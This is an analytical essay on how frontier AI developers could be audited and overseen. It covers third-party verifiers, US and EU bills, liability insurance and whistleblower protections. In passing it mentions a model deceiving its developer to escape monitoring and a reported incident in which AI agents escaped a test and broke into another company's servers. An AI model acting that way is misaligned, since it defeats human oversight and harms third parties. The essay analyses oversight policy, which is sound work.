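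Ball would certify the company instead of each model. Developers adjust their models almost weekly, and a legal threshold that covers only the most advanced models today will cover much smaller companies' models in a few years. A company certificate could cover security, research practices and the models the company uses only internally. Ball also points out that a private body could pass safety information between competitors, who might break antitrust law if they shared it directly.

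The weakness of a voluntary system is that developers with few assets may stay out. Protection from lawsuits is worth much less to them than to a rich developer with a lot to lose in court, because they could never pay for a major disaster anyway.

Ball was a fellow at Fathom, a non-profit that has turned the proposal into model legislation, and now works at OpenAI.

### Certificates as a defence in court

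California's SB 813, which Fathom backed, would have shielded developers from tort liability if they met standards set by a private organisation accredited by the state attorney general. It failed in the 2026 session.

Weil objects that such a shield gives a developer a reason to do only what earns the certificate. Suppose a safeguard costs $2 million and prevents $10 million of expected harm to other people. A developer that must pay for the harm will buy the safeguard. If a certificate protects the developer from claims for that harm and the standard doesn't require the safeguard, the developer can skip it and save the $2 million. Ball's shield would do less damage because it covers only misuse by customers, but misuse includes some of the worst dangers, such as cyberattacks.

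Connecticut has adopted a milder version. Its AI law, passed in spring 2026, creates a multi-year pilot in which the state's consumer protection department may approve up to five IVOs. According to Weil, their certification would help a company in court, but the court could still find that the company had been careless. This seems sensible for certificates from a new kind of organisation with no track record. Virginia has only asked a state commission to study IVOs.

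### The FRONTIER Act

The main federal proposal for IVOs is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July 2026. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) divides developers of models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations into three tiers:

- All of them must publish a report on each new model's capabilities, intended uses and risks.
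- Large developers must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and have an independent auditor check every year that they did. A developer is large if, over three years, it has revenue above $50 million and spends at least $1 billion on AI development.
- Very large developers, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of such spending, must also retain a licensed IVO.

The auditor checks whether the company followed its framework, while the IVO judges whether the framework and safeguards are good enough, so the IVO's opinion matters more. But the public might see only the audit report, which the developer would have to publish with redactions. According to PolicyRisk, which summarises bills, assessment reports given to the regulator would be exempt from freedom of information requests.

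The IVO would have a right to unredacted records at any time, whereas OpenAI's present assessors have to ask the company for more access.

The bill's safety test is vaguer. An IVO would judge whether a developer had reduced a model's catastrophic risk enough for the model's "anticipated benefits" to outweigh it. If two models each had a one in 1,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster, the expected loss from each would be $1 billion. A model with expected benefits of $500 million would fail the test, while an equally dangerous one with expected benefits of $5 billion would pass. Developers would have good reason to predict enormous benefits, and the people harmed by a disaster might receive few of them.

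An IVO could not stop a model by itself. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, renewable only on a fresh finding. The summary describes no automatic consequence when an assessment is unfavorable but the IVO finds no imminent catastrophic risk. The regulator or Congress might act on the assessment, but the developer could also carry on.

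Breaking an emergency order would cost up to $10 million per violation per day. For most other violations the maximum would be $1 million a day, or $365 million for one that lasts a year. That is less than 1 per cent of annual revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion a year.

Trahan published a summary of a revised bill on 19 November, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, report that the revised bill still relies on IVOs and lets the government block dangerous models, but sets no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte is not formally a sponsor of the new version, although Trahan says the two are still talking.

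### Government approval and government evaluators

Two other bills would give the government more control. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December 2026. Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy have published a draft of the SAFE AI Act. Like the FRONTIER Act, both would create a regulator in the Commerce Department.

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
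|---|---|---|---|
| Who examines the model | IVOs | IVOs | Government evaluators inside the company |
| Control over release | Government can block a dangerous model | Developer needs approval first | Model must meet government standards, and the government can block it |
| Stronger state laws | Remain in force | Remain in force | Remain in force |
| Sponsors | Democratic | Democratic | Two Democrats and one Republican |

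Laws that let the government block a model differ from laws that require its approval in who has the burden of proof. Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, a developer could demand a hearing at which the Secretary had to justify an emergency order. Under the MONITOR Act, the developer could not release the model until it had approval. When there is little evidence either way, the model can be released under the FRONTIER Act's rule but not under the MONITOR Act's. The engineers who opposed the *Challenger* launch lost their argument partly because their managers required them to prove that the boosters would fail.

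If models need approval, a slow regulator would hold back safe and useful ones along with dangerous ones. Hashim and colleagues say that the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach to releases. They also report that the White House's SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. A statute would be harder for a later administration to drop, and it could specify in advance what the auditors may see.

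The SAFE AI Act covers internal use as well as public release. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, require companies to set limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow and to keep a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could use these powers to ban fully automated AI research. Because ordinary products don't help design their successors, this differs from ordinary product certification, where no certifier has comparable power over how quickly a company improves its next product.

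The bill would also require incident reports and introduce civil penalties, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). The emergency powers would start almost at once, but most other measures would take 18 months, a delay that Hashim and colleagues consider the bill's biggest problem.

Government evaluators have no clients to lose, so they lack the most obvious reason to be lenient. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) warns that requiring government assessment would be effective only if CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release. But it also notes that there are only about five frontier laboratories, so a government could perhaps assess them faster and more independently than a private industry built from scratch. Comparison with the FAA supports this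 argument, because the FAA delegates work to manufacturers partly because it has thousands of products to oversee, while CAISI would have only a handful of companies. CAISI would still have to compete with those companies for the same specialists. Hiring them would not guarantee strict assessments either, since FAA managers sometimes overruled the agency's own engineers in Boeing's favour.

### What state laws require now

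California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework but not to undergo an audit. The framework must explain, among other things, how the developer uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the safeguards against them. When it releases a new frontier model, the developer must also state how far outside evaluators were involved, though it could comply by stating that they were barely involved.

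New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, closely follows California's law. Both laws require developers to describe their use of outside assessors but do not require an audit.

Disclosure is still useful, because a customer or journalist can ask why one developer used three outside evaluators and another used none. It also gives legislators evidence for later laws, which Singer and colleagues see as the purpose of SB 53. But it relies on somebody noticing a poor answer and being able to act on it.

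California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers of the largest models to hire an outside auditor every year from 2026. Legislators returned to the idea in December 2026 with a bill to station independent auditors inside the companies that build the most advanced models, according to PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026). Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) describes the bill as part of a wider set of proposals, some of them aimed at AI that improves itself.

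Congress could override such state laws, and its proposals for doing so have changed several times in 2026. The Great American AI Act, the draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act, would have suspended state laws on AI model development for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The July FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from adding their own rules on audits, transparency and incident reports for catastrophic risk. Trahan's summary listed the California and New York laws and a related Illinois law, SB 315, as examples of laws the bill targeted. A Senate draft described in Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) would also have overridden state AI laws. The three newest bills would leave stronger state laws in force.

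Developers can reasonably object to having to satisfy several states at once, particularly if each requires a separate audit of the same records. States could solve much of this problem by accepting one another's audits. A single weak federal audit would be cheaper for developers, but it would remove the chance to learn which state's audit works best.

### The European Union

The European Union's AI Act treats some uses of AI as high-risk, such as ranking job applicants or deciding who gets a loan. For most of these uses, the provider checks its own system against the Act's requirements and declares that it complies, which is a first-party check in ISO/IEC's terms. A biometric system, such as one that identifies faces, needs approval from a notified body (a private certifier like TÜV Rheinland) unless the provider has fully applied the relevant European standards. AI in a medical device goes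 through the device's existing approval process, which often involves a notified body too.

These duties were due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk systems. The EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other safety laws cover.

Frontier models come under separate rules on general-purpose AI, which began to apply in August 2025. The strictest rules are for models with "systemic risk". A model is presumed to be in this category if it was trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold. The provider must test the model, reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The EU AI Act itself does not require outsiders to do any of the testing.

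Companies can show that they comply with the Act by signing a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025. Signatories agree to test any model with systemic risk themselves and to have qualified independent evaluators test it too. They can skip the independent tests if the model is at least as safe as a similar one that has already been through the process, or if they have searched publicly for a suitable evaluator and failed to find one. The second exception is reasonable while evaluators are scarce, but a company could also qualify for it by offering terms that no good evaluator would accept.

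Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to examine general-purpose models itself and to fine their providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $50 billion a year, the maximum fine is $1.5 billion, about four times the yearly maximum for an ordinary violation of the July FRONTIER Act.

### Shopping for a lenient verifier

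Developers would typically choose and pay their IVOs. Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, expects developers to look for the most lenient IVO, and IVOs to compete for their business by being lenient. Weil compares them to the credit-rating agencies that gave high ratings to risky securities before the 2008 financial crisis, when the banks issuing the securities could take their business to another agency. The evidence from Gujarat's factory auditors also supports this prediction.

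Supporters of IVOs reply that the government can revoke the licence of any that is too lenient. How well this works depends on how many clients each IVO has. As with any paid certifier, leniency pays when the future fees $F$ from a client exceed the chance of discovery $q$ times the penalty. If an IVO has $n$ clients of equal value, losing its licence costs it $nF$, so leniency pays when

$$F > q\,nF, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad q < \frac{1}{n}$$

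An independent verification organisation (IVO) with 100 clients gains from being lenient to keep one of them only if the chance of being discovered and losing its licence is below 1 per cent. With five clients, the threshold is 20 per cent. An IVO with only one client loses all its business if that client leaves, so the threat of losing its licence deters leniency only if discovery is certain.

If there are about five frontier developers, five IVOs would have an average of one such client each. Licensing more IVOs makes them compete harder but leaves each with less business to lose. The problem would be smaller if IVOs also had many clients outside frontier AI who cared about the IVOs' reputations.

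Fines or lawsuits could raise the penalty. But PolicyRisk reports that the July FRONTIER Act would have given licensed IVOs broad immunity from lawsuits over the harms they assess, except for wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury. Some protection is understandable, since few organisations would assess a frontier model if one honest mistake could bankrupt them. But protecting everything short of wilful misconduct goes too far, because leniency is hardest to detect when an assessor fails to look for problems.

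As safeguards, the bill prohibited material misrepresentations in an IVO's reports and required GAO, the congressional audit office, to report every year on whether IVOs were independent of the AI industry. Neither stops a developer from choosing its own IVO. An amendment letting the regulator choose would be simple to write.

Weil objects more broadly to licensing IVOs, arguing that a government with enough expertise to catch a lenient IVO hardly needs IVOs, and that one without it cannot keep them honest. This is too strong as a general rule. In Gujarat, researchers re-checked only a fifth of the auditors' readings, which took much less work than doing every audit. The saving would be smaller with five frontier developers, since the government would need people who understood each of them, but those people could still re-check selected findings.

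The supporters' best argument is that private bodies can revise a test faster than an agency can, which is probably true. Capitol Releases quotes Andrew Freedman, Fathom's chief executive, as saying that writing perfect rules and freezing them in place won't work and that the government needs competing verifiers "who are accountable for real-world outcomes". That accountability is harder to achieve, because an IVO with immunity and a fixed fee loses little when the outcome is bad.

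### Making insurers do the checking

Weil would replace the IVO with an insurer. The law would require frontier developers to carry liability insurance, and the insurer would examine them before setting the premium. If it missed a serious danger, it would have to pay the claims. The insurer could hire the same experts an IVO would employ, or pay an independent firm to do the assessment, but that firm would then be working for a company that loses money if the assessment is wrong.

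Weil points to Underwriters Laboratories, which fire insurers supported in its early years, and to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. American car insurers fund the institute to rate cars, including on how well they avoid hitting pedestrians. Pedestrians have no say in which cars drivers buy, but a driver's insurer may have to pay if the car injures one. Weil thinks manufacturers' fees do less harm at Underwriters Laboratories today because the people a product might hurt are usually its buyers. But if an AI model attacks another company's computers, that company may never have been the developer's customer.

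The government's job would be easier too, because it would not have to decide which models are safe. It would set the minimum cover and check that insurers could pay, as it already does for other insurance.

Insurers would have little history to base prices on. Weil replies that they insured satellite launches before anyone had a record of satellite losses, and nuclear reactors before any had melted down. Insurers can charge more when they are unsure of the risk, which would give developers a reason to be open with them. Policies would last a year and cover the whole company. A major change, such as training a new frontier model or publishing a model's weights, would prompt a new assessment.

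Developers would still choose their insurers and would prefer cheap ones. Weil expects an insurer that charges too little to lose money, but the loss may not come for many years. If a developer has a 1 per cent chance each year of causing a large claim, a careless insurer has about a 90 per cent chance of going ten years without paying one, and its managers might collect bonuses throughout. Insurance therefore needs strict rules on capital, and Weil accepts that having money at stake is not enough to make an insurer careful.

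### Losses too large to insure

Insurance also works less well as the possible loss grows. Suppose that a developer has a 1 per cent chance each year of causing $1 billion of harm and a 0.01 per cent chance of causing $1 trillion, and that its policy pays at most $10 billion. In millions of dollars, the expected yearly losses are:

$$\text{to society: } 0.01\times 1{,}000 + 0.0001\times 1{,}000{,}000 = 110$$

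$$\text{to the insurer: } 0.01\times 1{,}000 + 0.0001\times 10{,}000 = 11$$

The catastrophe accounts for $100 million of society's expected loss but only $1 million of the insurer's. A safeguard that halved the chance of catastrophe would be worth $50 million a year to society but would reduce a fair premium by $500,000.

Weil acknowledges this limit and notes that COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, far more than any insurer could pay. But many precautions, such as protecting model weights and containing models during tests, reduce both ordinary losses and catastrophes. An insurer that requires them to limit smaller claims will also make a catastrophe less likely. However, an insurer would still have little reason to ask a developer to delay a model whose only serious danger was a catastrophe.

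For larger losses, Weil suggests a rule modeled on the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, under which an accident at one American nuclear reactor can lead to a charge on every licensed reactor. This would give AI developers a reason to worry about one another's safety and would make more money available to pay each claim. It would not make a developer pay more than it has, and competitors that had done nothing wrong would bear some of the cost.

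The government could also share the largest losses, as it does for terrorism under a programme that caps total payouts at $100 billion a year. That would help victims, but if taxpayers cover the loss without charging the developer, the developer has less reason to prevent it. Weil also suggests that courts award punitive damages after a near miss, based on the catastrophe that almost happened. Courts would then not have to wait for a disaster that nobody could pay for. But companies would have a strong reason to hide near misses, so this approach would depend on reliable ways to discover them.

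Weil would therefore keep public oversight for the most extreme risks, require insurers to disclose their assessments, and hold them liable for false ones. Under these conditions, insurance is a useful addition to government evaluation, but it cannot replace that evaluation for the dangers that worry legislators most.

### What AI companies say

AI companies have supported regulation in general more readily than particular bills. OpenAI advocated licensing for powerful models in 2023, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. In 2024 it opposed California's SB 1047, arguing that the bill would slow innovation and that the federal government should make such rules. Anthropic objected to an early version of SB 1047 that would have let the state penalise companies before any harm had occurred. After the bill was amended, Anthropic said its benefits probably outweighed its costs.

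Anthropic's objection applies to more than audits, but adopting it would weaken them considerably. Audits are useful mainly because they can find a problem before anyone is hurt. If the state can't act on an auditor's finding until harm occurs, the developer can ignore the finding until then.

By September 2026, the biggest AI companies were "clamoring for regulation", according to *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026). Schiff called independent monitors inside these companies one of the most promising suggestions and wanted to make such monitors compulsory for every company.

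Anthropic's draft bill suggests that supporters of monitors can still disagree about how much power monitors should have. Politico published a leaked copy in October 2026, while the company was circulating it to legislators. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that the bill could make dangerous models legally harder to stop than they already were. Anthropic had given METR's staff employee-like access that same month, but could withdraw it at any time.

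The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reports that civil society and labour groups, as well as industry groups, opposed the Great American AI Act in June. Small companies have the best case against requiring the same audit of every developer, since they can least afford one. The FRONTIER Act's tiers largely meet this objection, because a start-up that has not spent $1 billion on AI development would have to publish a report on its model but would not have to pay for an audit.

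## Whistleblowing at AI companies

An AI developer that has to hire an auditor can still withhold an unfavorable test result from the auditor, and the staff who ran the test may be the only people who know. If they report it, American law protects them much better when the company has broken a rule than when it has built something dangerous without breaking one.

### Dangers that break no law

Many whistleblower laws protect only reports of illegal acts. This limit matters less in older industries, because regulators have written rules against many of the dangers. A mechanic who sees a bad repair on an airliner can usually name the rule it breaks. San Francisco Public Press reports that the federal laws for aviation, rail and vehicle workers protect reports of hazards even when the hazard breaks no rule.

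AI is subject to far fewer rules than other high-risk engineering. In *Explainer-Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, Merken and Scarcella (2026) found no broad American requirement for developers to disclose deceptive behaviour or alarming new abilities that have not yet caused concrete harm. A company that discovers such behaviour in testing may be free to keep it secret, and an employee who reveals it may be breaking a confidentiality agreement to report something lawful.

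### OpenAI's exit terms

In 2024 the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI and refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that the refusal put at risk nearly $2 million of vested equity, a stake in the company that Kokotajlo had already earned. William Saunders, who left the same year, told a Senate hearing that departing staff would lose all their equity if they didn't sign, and that the agreement forbade them to reveal that they had signed. Outsiders therefore could not tell whether a former employee who stayed silent had no concerns or had agreed not to voice them.

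OpenAI backed down in May 2024, after journalists reported the terms. It said it would not cancel anyone's vested equity. It also removed the promise from its standard exit papers and released former employees from it, except where the company had made the same promise in return.

Kokotajlo later publicly accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety protocols and "recklessly racing" to build AI that surpasses human intelligence, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI bill* (2024).

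### The Right to Warn letter

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2024). Eleven of them had worked at OpenAI. The four who still worked there all signed anonymously. The letter argued that ordinary protections "focus on illegal activity", whereas many of the risks that worried the signatories were not yet regulated. It asked advanced AI companies to commit to four things:

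- They would not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish such criticism by withholding equity or other vested benefits.
- They would set up a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise.
- They would let staff raise concerns openly with any of these and with the public, as long as trade secrets were protected.
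- They would not retaliate against staff who published confidential information about risks after other processes had failed.

Companies have the most reason to object to the last request, because employees could decide for themselves that the other processes had failed. As a compromise, the signatories proposed that staff should never release confidential information unnecessarily and should first use an adequate anonymous process once one existed. They did not specify who would judge whether a process was adequate.

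OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns in October 2024. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, found that OpenAI was the only one of seven developers to have published its full whistleblowing policy. The others may have had good policies, but outsiders, including job applicants, could not check or compare them.

### What California protects

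The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and protects some employees who report a danger even when no law has been broken.

These "covered employees" are those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Such incidents include harm caused by stolen model weights, a death or injury after a developer loses control of a model, and a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research institute LawAI, explains that a court could read the definition to cover anyone who works on information security, or only part of the safety team.

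A covered employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" resulting from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property. The model must also contribute to that harm by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

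These limits exclude some serious dangers. A model that helps a criminal attack a power grid would not count, because a human is directing the attack. A model that is likely to kill hundreds of people one at a time would not count either. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An employee who had foreseen this might not have qualified, because the likely damage was probably well below $1 billion. LawAI also worries about how an employee would estimate the death toll of an event that has never happened.

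The employee can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague who has the power to investigate or correct the problem. The law does not explicitly protect anyone who goes to the press, even if the danger is imminent. LawAI also doubts that a member of Congress counts as a "federal authority".

### The anonymous channel

Large developers (those with annual revenue above $500 million) must also give covered employees a way to report anonymously inside the company. The company must update the reporter every month on its investigation. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except those accused in the report.

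This meets part of the letter's second request. Unlike at OceanGate, a warning should now reach the board even if the head of the project doesn't want it to. But the warning does not go to a regulator or independent organisation, and the company investigates itself.

Anonymity may also offer little protection. If only four people saw a test result, leaving a name off the report does little to hide who wrote it, and LawAI points out that the law does not forbid a company from trying to identify the author. An employee needs only good faith to use the channel, but needs reasonable cause to claim protection from retaliation. Someone who reports an honest but poorly supported concern could therefore use the channel properly, be identified, and have no claim under SB 53 if the company retaliates.

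### Remedies

In a retaliation suit, the burden of proof shifts to the company as it does under the aviation and nuclear laws. The employee can also ask a court for a temporary order while the case continues. The judge must consider whether refusing the order would frighten other employees into silence. If granted, the order stays in force during an appeal. For a fired engineer who has to pay rent, such an order may matter more than damages won years later.

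The fine for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, half of 1 per cent of what Kokotajlo stood to lose. A company with annual revenue of $500 million takes that in about every ten minutes. The prospect of paying damages and the employee's legal fees is a better deterrent. LawAI expects employees who win to receive damages, but Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, notes that SB 53 does not mention back pay or compensation and predicts long court disputes over both. San Francisco Public Press adds that the law does not mention companies cancelling an employee's equity either, although a court might well treat that as retaliation.

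### The late amendments

Early drafts of California's SB 53 protected contractors, board members and all employees. In the first week of September 2025, shortly before the final votes, amendments limited the new protections to "covered employees". An Assembly analysis lists the removal of contractors among the changes. San Francisco Public Press reports that contractors often outnumber employees at AI companies, and LawAI notes that developers often hire them to attack models to find weaknesses. In June 2025, an expert panel convened by the governor had recommended protecting contractors.

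Sunny Gandhi of Encode, a youth-led group that co-sponsored the bill, defended the compromise. Gandhi told the newspaper that AI companies had pressed the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, about trade secrets and bad publicity. Gandhi also said that if the law protected too many people, more of them might use the protection unfairly. Wiener called the law "a very bold new step" because it protects warnings about practices that may be legal.

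Gandhi's concern would be a good reason to limit who can receive secrets, but SB 53 already does that. Reports go to officials or to people inside the company, and they are exempt from California's public records law. A contractor who writes to the attorney general reveals no more than an employee who sends the same letter. Wiener is right that protecting people who report dangers that break no law was an advance for California, but it was not one for the country, since aviation workers already had this protection.

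Some criticism of SB 53 also goes too far. The law protects covered employees who report a catastrophic risk before any harm occurs, although San Francisco Public Press lists such warnings as unprotected. Whistleblowers need only reasonable cause to believe that a fault would do that much damage, although Tracy Rosenberg of the campaign group Oakland Privacy complained that they would need a crystal ball to prove it. Staff outside the safety team still have protection under California's older whistleblower law, which covers any employee who reports a legal violation, including one of SB 53.

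### An engineer finds a missing result

Suppose an engineer at a large developer maintains the computers that run its tests and has no responsibility for safety. The engineer finds in an old log that a model gave useful help with a biological weapon in 12 of 40 attempts. The company has already released the model and publicly reported that testing found no significant ability of this kind.

The engineer is probably not a covered employee, and so may not be protected for reporting the danger itself. But SB 53 prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and requires large developers to summarise the results of their risk assessments when they release a model. The missing result may therefore be evidence of a violation. If the engineer reports it as a violation to the attorney general or a manager, the older law applies.

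The engineer would be protected even if mistaken, as long as the belief was reasonable given what the log showed. For example, the safety team may have thrown out the test because a fault in the scoring program had counted refusals as successes. SB 53 excuses statements the company made reasonably and in good faith, so there may have been no violation.

Now suppose the model is still unreleased. The company has published nothing about it, so it has made no misleading statement. Unless the company has broken its own safety framework or failed to make some other required report, the engineer has found a danger but no violation. The table shows who would be protected for reporting to the attorney general.

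| Who reports | The company's public report hid the result | The model is unreleased and no rule is broken |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer outside the safety team | Protected | Probably not protected |
| Member of the safety team | Protected | Protected if the danger is catastrophic |
| Contractor | Probably not protected | Probably not protected |

The law is weakest in the right-hand column, where a warning could still prevent the release. An engineer in this position should describe any possible violation as well as the danger. But most engineers do not know the statute well enough to do this without a lawyer, and SB 53 requires companies to explain these rights only to covered employees.

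In New York, the same engineer would have a better case. The state's general whistleblower law protects employees who reasonably believe there is "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". LawAI notes that significant harm to one person can be enough, and that the law also protects contractors.

### The federal bills

Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would apply a similar standard nationwide. It would protect reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health, public safety or national security, without setting a minimum number of deaths. Luskin adds that the Act would cancel agreements forcing employees into private arbitration, whereas SB 53 allows them. Arbitration usually keeps a dispute out of open court, so other employees may never learn that a colleague raised the same concern.

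In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the defence bill that Congress passes every year. The draft Great American AI Act also contained whistleblower protections. As of late August 2026, Congress had passed neither of these nor Grassley's original bill. Sayidali and colleagues thought the defence bill gave the protections their best chance of a vote, and praised the amendment for including contractors, though Luskin reads Grassley's original bill as already covering them.

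Either version would fill most of the right-hand column of the table. The engineer could report the unreleased model without first working out which rule the company had broken or showing that the danger met California's threshold of more than 50 casualties. Federal employees have had protection under the same "substantial and specific" wording for decades, and courts have not required them to wait for a catastrophe, though critics of broad protection might call the wording vague.

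### Reporting under the EU's AI Act

The European Union still ties whistleblower protection to breaches of law, but its AI Act adds legal duties for AI companies. A company that provides a general-purpose model with systemic risk must assess and reduce that risk, so ignoring a dangerous test result may be illegal. Since August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has applied to reports of breaches of the Act.

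The directive protects employees, contractors, trainees, shareholders and former staff. It also covers relatives who might face retaliation at work because of the report. LawAI thinks California should have included family members, because in the San Francisco area both spouses often work in AI. The directive can also protect someone who goes public, for example if the authorities have failed to act in time or the public is in imminent danger.

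In November 2025 the European Commission's AI Office opened an online tool for reporting suspected breaches. People can report anonymously and still exchange messages with the office. The office employs technical specialists who can understand the reports, and the Commission can now act on them by demanding information from developers and fining them. An engineer in San Francisco could also send a report, but might struggle to hold an American employer to a European law against retaliation.

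### Disputes since 2025

In June 2026 Devin Kim, a former engineer at Elon Musk's xAI, sued the company and its parent, SpaceX. According to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026), Kim alleges that Musk expected proper safety testing but that xAI co-founder Jimmy Ba refused to carry it out. Kim also alleges that Ba fired Kim in September 2025, just before Kim was due to present on AI safety to the company's leaders. The companies did not immediately comment.

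Kim's complaint shows how lawyers work around the gap in the law by presenting a warning about danger as a warning about future unlawful acts. It argues that neglecting safety "virtually guaranteed" that xAI would commit such acts, from discrimination to spreading weapons of mass destruction. Under the proposed federal standard, Kim could have argued simply that the chatbot was dangerous.

In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive, within weeks of the executive objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about children's safety. OpenAI said the dismissal was for sexual discrimination against a male employee and was unrelated to those concerns. The executive denied discriminating against anyone. The timing is consistent with retaliation, but also with a real complaint that arrived that month by coincidence. Sayidali and colleagues conclude that almost nobody outside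 the company could prove which account is true.

The dispute most relevant to outside assessment began on 1 October 2026, when OpenAI announced that it had "parted ways" with three people. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026) names them as the researchers Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, citing the Wall Street Journal. All three had been posting about AI safety. Three weeks before the announcement, Korbak had written about being unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, and very happy to be allowed to say so.

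OpenAI said its investigation had confirmed that the three safety researchers it fired mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026) cites the Journal's report that the information had allegedly gone to an outside AI safety organisation. The researchers gave a different account in an open letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies and in posts online. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Korbak was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, the evaluator OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. He replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI models possible to monitor and, according to the letter, had removed sensitive details before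 sharing material.

The researchers also feared OpenAI might retreat from a recent safety commitment, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). OpenAI denied this and said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

Both accounts could be partly true, since someone doing an assigned job can still send out a document that company rules say should stay internal. The public does not know what the researchers shared, how clear the rules were, or whether OpenAI had tolerated the same conduct from people who criticised it less. The last question would matter most in court. OpenAI had tolerated weeks of public criticism, which supports its account a little, but a company can also wait to act until it has a better excuse.

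Whatever the facts, the case shows a gap in California's law. SB 53 does not protect an employee for telling METR about a danger, because METR is neither a government body nor a manager at OpenAI. The law does not protect evaluators either. The Right to Warn letter had asked for a way for employees to raise concerns with an independent expert organisation. Two years later, such organisations were working with the companies, but employees still had no legal protection for talking to them. If the researchers had raised the same concerns with their managers, those reports might be protected, and OpenAI would then have to show that it would have fired them anyway.

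### Reporting a danger without spreading it

An employee can usually prove that a danger exists without explaining how to reproduce it. Saunders, who signed the letter, distinguishes trade secrets from confidential information in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*. Trade secrets are details of how a company's systems work that would let a competitor copy them. Confidential information is anything the company has not published, including internal arguments and safety measures that give it no competitive advantage. A company may want to keep both private, but it has a much better reason to protect trade secrets.

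The engineer who found the missing test result could report the model's name, the date of the test, the score of 12 out of 40, the public statement that seems to contradict it, and where the company keeps the log. The report should leave out the testers' questions and the model's answers, because these might help someone build a weapon. It should also leave out the model's weights and training methods, which the attorney general does not need. An investigator can then demand the full record from the company. This works only if the company hasn't deleted it, so the engineer should report quickly and ask a lawyer before copying anything.

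A 2016 federal law also protects people from liability when they reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report a suspected violation of law. But this protection too depends on a suspected violation, so it may not help someone who reports a danger that breaks no law.

### Who should receive the report

Forty attempts are enough to show that the 12 successes were not due to chance. They don't show whether the answers would work in a laboratory, whether they included anything a library doesn't have, or whether the public version's safeguards would have blocked them. The recipient therefore needs a biologist, someone who knows how developers test models, and somewhere secure to keep the answers. It also needs a lawyer who can tell whether the company broke a rule, and the authority to make the company preserve its records.

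LawAI doubts that California's agencies have all of this yet. The attorney general has lawyers but no clear mandate to act when no law has been broken. The state's Office of Emergency Services, which receives companies' incident reports, has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour. No federal agency has established authority over these risks either.

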